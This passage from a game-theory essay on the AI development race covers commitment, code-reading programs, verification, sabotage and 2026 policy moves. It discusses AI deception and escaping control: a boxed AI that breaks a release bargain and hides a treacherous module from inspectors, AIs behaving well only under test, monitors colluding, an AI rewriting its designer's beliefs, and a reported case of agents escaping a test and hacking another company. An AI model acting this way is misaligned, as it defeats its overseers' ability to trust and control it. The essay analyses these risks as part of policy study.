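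Gauthier (1983), in *The Incompleat Egoist*, took this back and set out to show that egoism defeats itself. He saw that to convince an egoist, he had to show that egoism makes the egoist himself worse off. It was not enough to show that two egoists do worse than two cooperators, because either egoist can reply that he made his own best choice and was harmed by the other's.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier argues that people can partly tell whether others are inclined to cooperate. A straightforward maximiser defects whenever defecting gives a higher payoff. A constrained maximiser cooperates with people who seem likely to cooperate, and defects against everyone else. If others could always tell the two apart, constrained maximisers would get R with each other, while straightforward maximisers would always get P.

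Since people are only "translucent", as Gauthier put it, the argument depends on how often they recognise each other correctly. Let f be the share of constrained maximisers in the population and y the chance that two of them recognise each other and cooperate. Let e be the chance that a constrained maximiser cooperates with a straightforward one and gets exploited. In all other meetings both players defect. Being a constrained maximiser then pays more if

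y/e > (T − P)/(R − P) + ((1 − f)/f) × (P − S)/(R − P).

The table shows how many times likelier recognition has to be than exploitation.

| Share of constrained maximisers | Payoffs 5, 3, 1, 0 | Race model, q = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly everyone | 2 | 2.1 |
| Half | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| One in ten | 6.5 | 21 |

Cooperation is harder to justify in the race than in the textbook game because a government that pauses alone loses so much. A government that expects few others to be constrained maximisers would have to be extremely good at spotting them for cooperation to be rational.

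Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, refined this model and concluded that it fails as an account of strategic choice. The model arguably applies only to a single person joining a population of people who follow fixed rules. The formula treats f as a given number, but if two rival governments are both deciding what kind of player to be, neither can take the other's character as given. *Rationality, Transparency, and Evolutionary Selection* argues that the idea of players who can see each other's decision procedures completely is logically inconsistent, and offers a consistent model of partial transparency that does produce conditional cooperation.

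Critics also question whether cooperating is still rational at the moment of action. Suppose Cinque has recognised Tanya as a constrained maximiser and has already cooperated. Tanya now gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. Gauthier held that if it was rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Critics reply that a disposition can be worth having even if acting on it is sometimes foolish.

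### Programs that read each other's code

A computer program runs as written, so designing one lets a player commit to a strategy without having to resist the temptation to abandon it later. Moshe Tennenholtz used this fact in 2004 to define program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that receives the other's source code and returns a move. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) defines the programs as being in equilibrium if no player could do better by submitting a different one.

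In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) describe Tennenholtz's solution to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, a program that cooperates if the other program's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. In a race with a 5 per cent risk, if both sides submit this program, both pause and get 0. A side that submits anything else faces a rival that builds, so it gets −4.5 at best. Two programs that always build are also in equilibrium, so reading code makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. According to *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), Kalai and colleagues extended the idea in 2010 to conditional commitments in general, including for players who may decline to commit. The same paper warns that requiring players to reveal their strategy or source code may be impractical.

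Tennenholtz's program is brittle. Andrew Critch notes in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) that adding a comment to one copy makes the other copy defect, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) compare a population of these programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A designer could add a list of approved programs, but would then have to decide in advance which programs to trust.

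An alternative is a program called FairBot, which looks for a proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. As long as its system of logic proves only true statements, no opponent can exploit it. Predicting what two FairBots will do is harder, because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will.

Let A be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". If a proof of A exists, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes A true. This follows from the code, so the logical system can prove "if A is provable, then A is true". Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows that whenever such a system can prove this about a statement, it can also prove the statement itself. A proof of A therefore exists, both programs find it, and both cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result. FairBot avoids the ambiguity between two conditional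 promises because it acts on a proof of cooperation and never looks for a proof of defection. Two FairBots written in different programming languages also cooperate.

No real program can search for proofs forever, but the result also holds if each program looks only at proofs up to a long enough maximum length. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked this with the proof assistant Lean in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. They also worked out what happens when a program that defects unless it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates meets one that cooperates unless it finds a proof that its opponent defects. Swapping the two moves turns each program into the other, and any proof about one into a proof about the other, so they must make opposite moves. The program that demands proof of cooperation can't be exploited, so it defects and the other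 cooperates. In a race, a side that builds unless it has proof of a pause would therefore exploit a side that pauses unless it has proof of building.

Barasz and colleagues thought FairBot too generous, because it cooperates even with a program that cooperates unconditionally. Their PrudentBot cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent will cooperate with it and that the opponent would defect against a constant defector. Two PrudentBots cooperate with each other, but a PrudentBot defects against an unconditional cooperator, which would cooperate anyway. A builder that had unconditionally promised to pause would therefore lose to PrudentBot, as it does to the causal reasoner in the first table.

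Barasz and colleagues asked whether their results imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in one-shot prisoner's dilemmas, and answered "no, not yet". The players need a perfectly reliable way to exchange code, and the proof searches might take impossibly long. They thought governments and companies might resemble their programs more than people do, but that applying the results to these institutions would not be straightforward.

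A program can also simulate its opponent instead of searching for a proof, but two programs that simulate each other may never stop. A program designed by Oesterheld solves this by cooperating outright with a small probability, and otherwise simulating its opponent and copying its move. If that probability is 1 per cent, two such programs run through about a hundred levels of simulation on average before one cooperates outright, and every level above it then cooperates too. In the race at a 5 per cent risk, a rival that always builds gets about −4.4 against this program, while a rival that submits the same program gets 0.

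### Sharing secrets only with a cooperator

Two sides that can commit may still fail to agree because one knows something the other doesn't. In an example from DiGiovanni and Clifton, two countries dispute some territory, and the first offers the second a share. The first country doesn't know whether the second has a strong army. The second could let inspectors see its forces, but they would also find its weak point, which would make a sneak attack worthwhile. A strong second country therefore refuses inspection. If the first country thinks a strong army is unlikely, it makes a low offer, which a strong second country rejects, and they go to war.

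DiGiovanni and Clifton propose programs that also make disclosure conditional, so that the second country's program reveals its secrets only if the first country's program will keep to the agreed deal. They prove that these programs can sustain every outcome in which each player gets at least what it could expect if the others punished it, including outcomes that leave no further gains to share. A laboratory would need something similar if it could prove it had paused only by opening its models to a rival that might copy them.

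In practice, it is hard to prove that the code you show is the code that will act, and showing it may reveal the secrets it is supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that two AI agents could put copies of themselves in a sealed box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only the permitted results. If a copy tried to send out anything else, the box would erase its contents. They say that neither today's AI systems nor human institutions have the transparency and ability to commit that this would require.

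Partial transparency may be enough, though only if it reveals what the program will do. Suppose each player can always swap its program for one that looks the same to the rival but makes a different move. Duclaux and colleagues prove that the only pure equilibrium outcomes are then those of the original game, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. Testing an AI does not solve this if the AI can tell a test from the real decision, because it can then behave well in every test and still defect. In their experiments with prisoner's dilemma programs, more transparency led to more cooperation in nearly every setting. (They were worried by this, since AIs that are supposed to check one another's work might use such cooperation to collude.)

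### When the codes are hidden: the 2009 exchange

In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai imagined that Omega, an all-powerful being who appears in many decision theory puzzles, asks two people to design an AI each. The AIs first face some problems alone, such as Newcomb's problem, and then play one prisoner's dilemma against each other without seeing each other's code. Each designer's reward is their own AI's total score. Dai did not think it irrational for people to defect in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. The designers are the real players, and the AIs only carry out their strategies, so both designers should want their AIs to defect.

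This was a problem for the decision theory that Yudkowsky was then developing, a forerunner of functional decision theory. Two AIs that each knew the other used it would cooperate. A designer who wanted the AI to defect would have to add an exception, and Dai thought that a correct theory should not need exceptions. Dai proposed instead an AI that works out, for each situation, what its creator would have entered in a giant table of instructions given unlimited time, and then does that. Such an AI would take one box in Newcomb's problem and defect in the prisoner's dilemma.

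Yudkowsky asked why anyone would want the two AIs to defect against each other. Dai answered that nobody wants this, but that it is inevitable because the designers' minds are not logically related. Yudkowsky considered this a contradiction, because Dai had applied the same reasoning to both designers and concluded that both would defect, which amounts to predicting that their choices will match. Yudkowsky argued that although the designers are physically independent, anyone who says that nearly everybody will defect is already guessing what is in other people's code.

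Dai then tried to break the link with two hypothetical examples. In the first, a brain lesion makes one designer build an AI that defects, without affecting that designer's skill. This designer takes everyone else's money. In the second, Yudkowsky convinces everybody except Dai, who pretends to agree and secretly builds a defecting AI. The AI destroys the last piece of evidence by altering Dai's brain so that Dai believes the AI is a cooperator, and then beats every other AI.

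Yudkowsky replied that the lesion has to be rare and unpredictable, because if designers predictably make this choice, other AIs will expect it and defect against theirs. The proposal was also to build an AI that cooperates if and only if its opponent's move would match its own, not one that always cooperates. Such an AI will defect against an opponent whose move does not depend on its own, without any special instruction.

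Dai eventually described the disagreement in terms of a mixed population, in which some designers build AIs that follow Yudkowsky's rule, others build AIs that always defect, and nobody can tell them apart. Take the race payoffs at a 5 per cent risk, and suppose that 90 per cent of AIs follow the rule. If the followers pause, they get an average of 0.1 × −14 = −1.4 each. If the rule told them to build, everyone would get −4.5, so they pause. The AIs that always build get an average of 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × −4.5, or about 4. If fewer than 68 per cent follow the rule, its followers build as well, and every AI gets −4.5. Dai had remarked earlier that within one world the defecting kind of AI can't do worse than Yudkowsky's kind, but a world full of defectors does worse than a world full of Yudkowsky's AIs. In this example, the constant builders get about 4 in the mixed population while the rule-followers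 get −1.4, but a world of constant builders gets −4.5 each and a world of rule-followers gets 0.

Dai established that handing the decision to an AI does not help if its code is hidden, because the rival can't see what the AI has committed to do. An AI that always defects has no reason to rewrite itself as a conditional cooperator if it can't prove that it has done so, since others will treat it the same either way. Duclaux and colleagues' theorem about undetectable changes supports Dai's argument. Yudkowsky also granted that if AIs start out with little in common, the few that follow his rule should defect.

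Yudkowsky showed that Dai had assumed the designers' independence without arguing for it. He also showed that a conditional cooperator does not let itself be exploited, because it defects whenever its opponent's choice is unrelated to its own. Neither of them settled how many designers reason alike. Yudkowsky wanted to leave the estimate to the AIs, and Dai doubted that nearly all designers do. Dai also pointed out that nearly all of them would have to reason alike for cooperation to be rational if defectors could use their winnings to gather more resources, because a single defector might then end up with everything. Defectors could do this in a race for a singleton, so when nobody can read anyone else's code, Dai's side of the argument is safer to act on.

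### Why such an AI need not be kind to people

AIs may be able to cooperate with one another for purely selfish reasons, but Soares, who developed functional decision theory with Yudkowsky, argued in 2022 against hoping that an AI with alien goals might therefore make a deal with humanity. An agent that follows such a theory cooperates only to get more of what it wants, and only if the other party's choice depends on its own, so it would defect in a prisoner's dilemma against a rock with the word "cooperate" written on it.

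Soares imagines people who hold an AI that cares only about paperclips in a secure box and offer to release it in return for half the universe. The AI gains from keeping this bargain only if they would have refused to release an AI that was going to break it. People who can't read its mind can't make their decision depend on that. If they think there is an even chance that it will keep the bargain, and decide that a quarter of the universe on average is a good deal, they will release honest and dishonest AIs alike, and the dishonest ones will get twice as many paperclips. An AI could even add a hidden part to its mind that lets it betray people who can't find that part while cooperating with those who can. Soares concludes that people who understood minds well enough to enforce the bargain could probably build an AI that shared their values, and would not need to bargain.

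Someone might hope for a much smaller gift, such as a single star system, which is about one part in 10²⁴ of what the AI could reach. The AI might think that gift worth making if it saw even a one in 10²⁴ chance that people had read it correctly. Soares guesses that a superintelligence could put the chance even lower. That would take about as much evidence as 80 coin tosses provide, and the AI could get some of it by noticing that people had looked in the wrong place. His main argument requires only that people can't tell a trustworthy AI from a treacherous one, so it doesn't depend on this guess.

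A government that promises its rival a share of the benefits of a safe win has the same problem if it relies on an AI to keep the promise. The rival must be able to verify that the government instructed the AI to share the benefits and that the AI will do so when nobody can stop it.

### Races to commit first

The power to make commitments can start a race to commit first. Suppose, as in the earlier Chicken example, that the risk is 5 per cent when one side builds alone and 20 per cent when both build. If one side visibly binds itself to build, the rival gets −14 by pausing or −18 by building, so it pauses and the first side gets 5. If both bind themselves at the same moment, both get −18. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the classic example of a driver who detaches the steering wheel and makes a show of throwing it out of the car. It also warns of an "arms race" in commitments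 between AI assistants of differing abilities.

In a prisoner's dilemma between equals, committing first brings no such advantage. Committing to build achieves nothing against a rival who will build anyway, and a conditional promise to pause gives both sides 0, whoever makes it. Committing first becomes an advantage again if the two sides can bargain over the terms, for example if one can pay the other to pause. At a 5 per cent risk, a side that pays 3 for a mutual pause ends up with −3, which is better than the −4.5 from a mutual race. Each side therefore wants to be the first to announce that it will pause only if it receives 3. If both bind themselves to this demand, neither pays and both build. Using programs that read each other's code does not remove this problem. FairBot can find a proof of cooperation when there is only one way to cooperate, but Barasz and colleagues had no answer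 for games in which the players must also agree on how to divide the gains.

With more than two players, the order of commitments can decide whether a threat works. *Which Games are Unaffected by Absolute Commitments?* (2023) describes a game in which one player gains by threatening a second, and a third wants to prevent this. The third player can nullify the threat by committing first, but if it commits last, its offer of help comes too late to stop the threat. Both the third player and the one making the threat therefore have a reason to commit before they know much about the situation.

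*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) lists other dangers. Whoever can make believable promises may also be able to make believable threats. A ransomware gang, for example, earns more if its victims are sure that payment will bring back their data. Some commitments are credible only if no human can intervene, which gives governments a reason to hand decisions to machines. And when many parties have made commitments that depend on one another, a few triggered by mistake can set off the rest.

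A conditional promise to pause can fail even if both sides want to keep it. Suppose each of two builders has an automatic system that resumes building as soon as it detects the rival building, and each system has a 2 per cent chance of a false alarm each year. Over ten years, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one system gives a false alarm and resumes building. The other will then detect real building and respond as designed. An official with the power to cancel the response could prevent this, but the rival would then have some reason to doubt that the response would come.

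## Making a promise to slow down that rivals can check

Governments and companies cannot submit a program for the other side to read, but they can admit inspectors, pass laws and threaten to wreck a rival's project. Any of these can support a conditional promise to pause if it exposes cheating in time or makes cheating less attractive. In 2026 the heads of the leading American AI companies began asking for such arrangements. The American and Chinese governments agreed to talk about AI but did not agree to slow its development.

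### How good the checking has to be

Suppose both sides in the race model have promised to pause, and each will start building if it catches the other cheating. Let d be the chance that a side catches a cheat early enough for an even race to follow. A cheat then gets T with probability 1 − d and P with probability d, while keeping the pause is worth 0. Cheating does not pay if

d > T / (T − P).

With V = 10 and D = 90, the numbers are as follows.

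| Risk of catastrophe | Building alone (T) | Mutual race (P) | Detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | −0.9 | 91% |
| 5% | 5 | −4.5 | 53% |
| 9% | 1 | −8.1 | 11% |

When racing carries little risk, the race that follows discovery barely punishes the cheater, so inspectors have to catch nearly every cheat to deter cheating. When the risk is close to the level at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt, inspectors can miss most cheats and still deter cheating.

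A cheat that is caught may still have a head start in the race that follows. If it wins that race with probability h, the race is worth (2h − 1)(1 − q)V − qD to it. At a 5 per cent risk and h = 70 per cent, that value is −0.7, and the probability of detection needed to deter cheating rises from 53 to 88 per cent. If h is above 74 per cent, cheating is better for it than keeping the promise, even when discovery is certain.

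Checking also protects the side that keeps its word. At a 5 per cent risk, pausing while the rival builds is worth −14, which is 9.5 worse than racing. If the side that pauses has a 90 per cent chance of finding out in time, its expected payoff is −5.45, which is only about 1 worse than racing.

### Inspecting chips and data centres

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) studied how states could check one another's compliance with agreements on AI. Satellites and spies can show roughly how much a rival is investing in chips and electricity, but states can't learn what the chips are computing without the rival's cooperation. The Oxford-led team concentrated on chips because physical objects are easier to control than data or algorithms. One of their schemes would need purpose-built checking devices inside data centres and a special data centre,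 verified by both sides, that could analyse confidential information without revealing it.

They judged that states could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project, but would need about five years of serious effort before they could verify rules about what data centres compute, which a pause would require. Baker (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, likewise concluded that significant technical progress is needed before states can check such rules with confidence.

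The main political obstacle is that the openness needed to prove compliance may also expose military and commercial secrets. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, contributors to *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), think AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Nuclear weapons need distinctive facilities, but military and civilian AI often work the same way, so inspectors would have to look deep into both. They propose that a cartel of leading states and companies make military AI visibly different from civilian AI. That would make inspection easier but would not slow anyone down.

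Aschenbrenner has a more basic objection, that breaking out of an agreement would be too easy and too rewarding for any agreement to last. A country with thousands of nuclear warheads gains little by secretly building a few hundred more, but a country that secretly resumed work on AI might gain a permanent lead. In the race model, easy breakout means a low d and a high h, and a large reward means a high T.

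Harack and colleagues expected verification to be workable, even though they assumed that states could train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency and that better algorithms would quickly make a given number of chips more capable. Both assumptions make cheating easier. But a cheat would still need hidden chips or a way to defeat the checking devices, and acquiring either takes time, during which the other side may notice.

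Inspection does not change the reward, but the reward may be smaller than Aschenbrenner supposes. In the same volume, the political scientist James Fearon argues that even a state with AGI could not reliably disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, because it could not test the attack in advance and the defender could use decoys. If this halves V to 5, the probability of detection needed at a 5 per cent risk falls from 53 per cent to about 5 per cent.

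The answer's weak point is that the checks may not be built in time. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet. Aschenbrenner's objection is therefore strong against a treaty that depends on checks nobody has built, but much weaker once the checks exist. Harack and colleagues cite a precedent from the end of the Cold War, when new ways of verifying missiles helped make the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles possible.

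### Outsiders inside the laboratory

Counting chips does not show whether a company is training its next model carefully. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed that every leading company give outside evaluators the kind of ongoing access an employee has. The evaluators would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its training methods as well as its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for others, and Altman said OpenAI would follow, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

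Evaluators let rivals see what would otherwise be hidden, including models that a company uses internally before release. That lack of visibility made pacing fragile in Fudenberg and Koh's model. A company also risks little by admitting evaluators before its rivals do, since this does not oblige it to slow down. But evaluators can only report a breach, and their report helps only if rivals trust them. On 29 September, six technology executives signed a White House accord that includes outside audits. The accord names no common auditor and sets no single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out. President Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable, and no Chinese company signed it.

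### One law for every firm

A law can change the payoffs. It stops domestic rivals too, so nobody in the country has to pause alone, and its penalties reduce the temptation to cheat. But fines alone would not be enough in a race for a singleton. At a 5 per cent risk, a regulator that catches half of all cheats after the event would need a penalty worth more than 10, the whole value of winning. No court could collect that from a firm that had just gained control of everything, so the regulator has to be able to stop a project before it finishes.

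Some American bills would provide that power. The Frontier Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The US government has already suspended Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for several weeks under export controls and made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6, according to Fortune (2026). Those measures restricted access to finished models but did not stop anyone from training new ones.

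Without a law, companies that agree to slow down together may face legal trouble for colluding. Amodei acknowledged that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult and need government support. *10 Ways AI Labs Can Limit Antitrust Risks Of Safety Pacts* (Seul, Kully and Serafino, 2026) is written for lawyers facing this problem.

Passing a strong law will be hard even after the Democrats' large gains in the November elections. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks an AI bill could probably get the 60 Senate votes needed to end a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take 67, and the Democrats will have 56. An American law would also leave Chinese labs free to continue, so it could solve the dilemma between firms but not the one between countries.

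### Threatening to sabotage a rival

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states would sabotage any rival's AI project that threatened to dominate them, beginning with cyberattacks and going as far as strikes on data centres if necessary. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It needs no treaty. If the threat is believable, it lowers T, because a lone builder expects to lose its project before it can win.

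Whether the threat is believable depends on what the attacker would suffer. An attack that is certain to work returns the attacker to 0, minus the harm from any retaliation. Joining the race at a 5 per cent risk of catastrophe is worth −4.5, so attacking is better only if retaliation does less than 4.5 of harm. On a scale where catastrophe is −90, each side in a war between nuclear powers would probably lose much more than 4.5, so the threat is most believable when the attack is unlikely to start one.

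Covert attacks fit that description, but they are hard to deter by threatening punishment. The political scientist Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND volume, points out that a state may not know who carried out a cyberattack, an act of sabotage or an assassination. Attackers could then attack projects that break no agreement. A state might also attack because it wrongly believes its rival is close to a disarming strike.

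Sabotage is hard to combine with inspection. When a side shows inspectors where its chips are, it also shows them what to attack. If it spreads its training across many sites to survive an attack, inspectors have more places to check. Threats of sabotage can also become part of the rivalry instead of restraining it, as in Root's model, where the United States and China end up sabotaging each other.

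### What the companies have asked for

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, published the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They wrote that every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The blogger thezvi noted in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that they were asking for preparation, not for a slowdown now. The letter did not commit its signatories or their employers to anything.

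Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, says that Anthropic and OpenAI see a prisoner's dilemma, because neither wants to slow down without assurance that the other will not exploit it. Their reluctance also fits a stag hunt, since in both games pausing alone is worse than racing. But a company that would slow down once it had this assurance is in a stag hunt.

Amodei's position is closer to a prisoner's dilemma between companies. Anthropic has delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei called very substantial given that American laboratories are rarely more than a few months apart. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic also waits 14 days before using each new frontier model in research on its successors, except for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to impose a wait of 60 to 90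 days on everyone, which suggests Anthropic would accept a much longer wait if the law also bound its rivals.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build AI first and the technology has great benefits. A halt might be infeasible in any of these games, but someone who would find it undesirable even if everyone joined is in deadlock over a halt. Amodei could still be in a prisoner's dilemma over a slower pace.

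Altman's position has moved closer to a stag hunt. He endorsed Amodei's September call within hours, and on 30 November he and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman argued for shared limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They warned that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control. If so, building it alone is dangerous too, which lowers T. The limits are still only a proposal, but Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI had already paused some of its frontier development after its agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

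Hassabis supported the September call and later endorsed a proposal by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. A willingness to join if others join fits a stag hunt, though Hassabis did not commit Google DeepMind to a particular pace. Musk wrote that "Dario is right" but that research was unlikely to slow, although companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Expecting everyone to keep building fits a prisoner's dilemma, or a stag hunt in which the players no longer trust each other. Withholding a release would not pause development, because the company would still have the model.

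David Sacks, President Trump's adviser, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies were seeking rules that small competitors could not afford to follow. If Sacks is right, the companies would profit from such rules whether or not AI was dangerous, so their requests are weak evidence of which game they think they are in. Anthropic did accept a costly delay before any law required one, which is some evidence against his charge, although the delay may also have won it goodwill in Congress. Sacks's distrust of China fits a stag hunt, in which each side cooperates only if it expects the other to.

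None of this has produced a binding limit. On 2 December, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, VandeHei and Allen (2026) wrote in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that there were "no new laws, no real enforcement".

### What the two governments have agreed

President Trump rejected the September call and called the idea that AI would take over the world a "hoax". Before meeting President Xi later that month, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). After the meeting, he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes" because it was at least a year ahead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

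A side is in deadlock when it prefers a mutual race to a mutual pause. Under the formula for a race with a head start, a side that sees no risk has this preference whenever its chance of winning is better than even. At a 5 per cent risk, it would need a chance above 74 per cent.

China's objection leads to the same refusal, but from the side that is behind. Amodei had urged democracies to keep their lead over autocracies "as large as possible" while they slowed down, and China's foreign ministry replied that "narratives of threat" disrupt global AI governance. Leia Wang, a scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, said in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* that Beijing sees a slowdown as an American attempt to assert technological dominance. A government that prefers racing to a pause that keeps it behind is also in deadlock.

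President Trump fears that a slowdown would cost the United States its lead, and Beijing fears that it would make that lead permanent. The same pause could not do both, so the two governments may be rejecting different agreements, and neither has proposed a specific one. President Xi has also warned about losing control of AI and called for keeping it under human control, which would fit a stag hunt if he thought the danger large enough. Matt Sheehan, also at Carnegie, suggests that each country reduce risks for its own security, whatever the other does. Such measures need no inspectors, because each side benefits from its own even if the other takes none.

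At the September summit the American and Chinese governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments that match closely on these two points. Neither quoted passage mentions the pace of development.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when President Trump opposed global rules on AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A day later he said that AI "may be too super" and that he and President Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that he did not say what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate them. A president who thinks AI could be too powerful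 no longer puts q at zero, so a pause can be worth more to him than a race.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported only that President Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). Even if they had signed such a promise, it would be among the hardest to check, because Harack and colleagues expect verification of rules on AI weapons to still be limited after five years of work. The incident channel could stop a false alarm from restarting a race, but it would not reveal a secret project.

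## Adjusting for unequal positions and unequal stakes

Most of the calculations so far give both sides the same payoffs, but real rivals differ in how far along they are, how much they want to win and how dangerous they think a hurried build would be. For example, two governments might both have V = 10 and D = 90, while the cautious one puts the risk of catastrophe at 20 per cent and the confident one at 5 per cent. Each cell below gives the cautious side's payoff first and the confident side's second, each by that side's own estimate.

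| | Confident side pauses | Confident side builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Cautious side pauses** | 0, 0 | −26, 5 |
| **Cautious side builds** | −10, −14 | −18, −4.5 |

The cautious side would pause if its rival did. The confident side does better by building, regardless of what its rival does. The cautious side can predict this, so it builds too, because it gets −18 if both build and −26 if it pauses alone. Both end up in a race that they consider worse than a mutual pause.

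The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a common knowledge prisoner's dilemma. Tanya could decide to defect knowing only her own payoffs, but the cautious side builds only because it knows the confident side's payoffs and expects it to act on them. Even if the cautious side put the danger at 50 or 90 per cent, it would still build against a rival who builds, so only a change in the confident side's payoffs or beliefs can save the pause.

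The order of moves can also make a mutual pause work. If the confident side has to move first, in plain view and in a way it can't easily reverse, it knows that the cautious side will copy it. It then chooses between 0 for a mutual pause and −4.5 for a mutual race, so it pauses. As in a stag hunt where players take turns, neither side has to promise anything. If the cautious side moves first, a mutual pause fails because the confident side answers a pause by building.

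### When one side has little at stake

A dilemma can also be lopsided because the same choice matters far more to one player than to the other. The payoffs in this table are in dollars, with the high-stakes player's listed first.

| | Low-stakes player cooperates | Low-stakes player defects |
|---|---|---|
| **High-stakes player cooperates** | 300, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **High-stakes player defects** | 500, 0 | 100, 1 |

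The high-stakes player has Tanya's payoffs multiplied by 100, so both players have the same reason to defect as she does. That reason doesn't depend on comparing one player's payoffs with the other's. But the payoffs are in dollars, so they can be compared. The total is largest, at $500, when the low-stakes player cooperates and the high-stakes player defects, while mutual cooperation yields only $303.

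If two players had to agree on a rule before a coin toss assigned their roles, they would choose that lopsided outcome because it pays each of them $250 on average, compared with $151.50 for mutual cooperation and $50.50 for mutual defection. People often behave as if they had made such an agreement, and would give up ten cents to save a stranger's life without calculating.

Once the coin has landed, the low-stakes player loses a dollar by cooperating and gets nothing in return. One argument for cooperating anyway is that a player should follow the rule it would have chosen beforehand, as the AI that Dai proposed in 2009 would. This makes sense only if the other player would have made the same sacrifice with the roles reversed. A sceptic will object that nobody has evidence of such a reversal, and that an imaginary world can justify any sacrifice. The reply is that a player who doesn't yet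 know which dilemmas it will face has no reason to expect them all to favour the same side.

That reply has some force for players who meet many small dilemmas, but little in a race for a singleton, which happens once, between governments that already know their positions. Assuming that the players reason alike doesn't solve the problem either. *Symmetry warrants rational cooperation by co-action in Social Dilemmas* (2015) derives cooperation between like-minded players for games with symmetric payoffs. When payoffs are asymmetric, two players who reason identically can arrive at a rule under which one cooperates and the other defects.

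Goodwill is a better reason to cooperate. If the low-stakes player values the other's dollar at more than two-thirds of 1 per cent of its own, cooperating becomes its dominant move. Without goodwill, it should defect unless someone pays it not to. The payment could be small, since cooperating costs the low-stakes player $1 and is worth $400 to a high-stakes player who defects.

### A leader and a laggard

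Rival states differ most obviously in how close they are to finishing. Roussel and colleagues, whose thresholds for two equally capable states came up earlier, designed their model to cover a leader and a laggard as well. Four quantities describe the race:

- The capability gap, Δ, is how far the leader is ahead. It is 0 if the two are level.
- The winner's advantage, W, runs from 0 to 1. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe defeat is worth 1 − W, so at W = 1 the loser gets nothing.
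- C is the cost of losing control of the AI, on the same scale. Both states pay it, whichever of them was careless.
- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence. If it is small, even a slight lead almost guarantees victory.

In the model, a state that races and wins keeps control of its AI with probability s = 0.85. A state that pauses and still wins is certain to keep control. Somebody wins even if both pause. If both states make the same move, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)). Racing against a rival who pauses has the same effect as adding 1 − s = 0.15 to one's own capability.

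Take Δ = 0.2, σ = 0.1 and W = 1. If both pause or both race, the leader wins 88 per cent of the time and the laggard 12 per cent. If only the laggard races, it cuts the gap to 0.05 and wins 38 per cent of the time. If only the leader races, it wins 97 per cent of the time.

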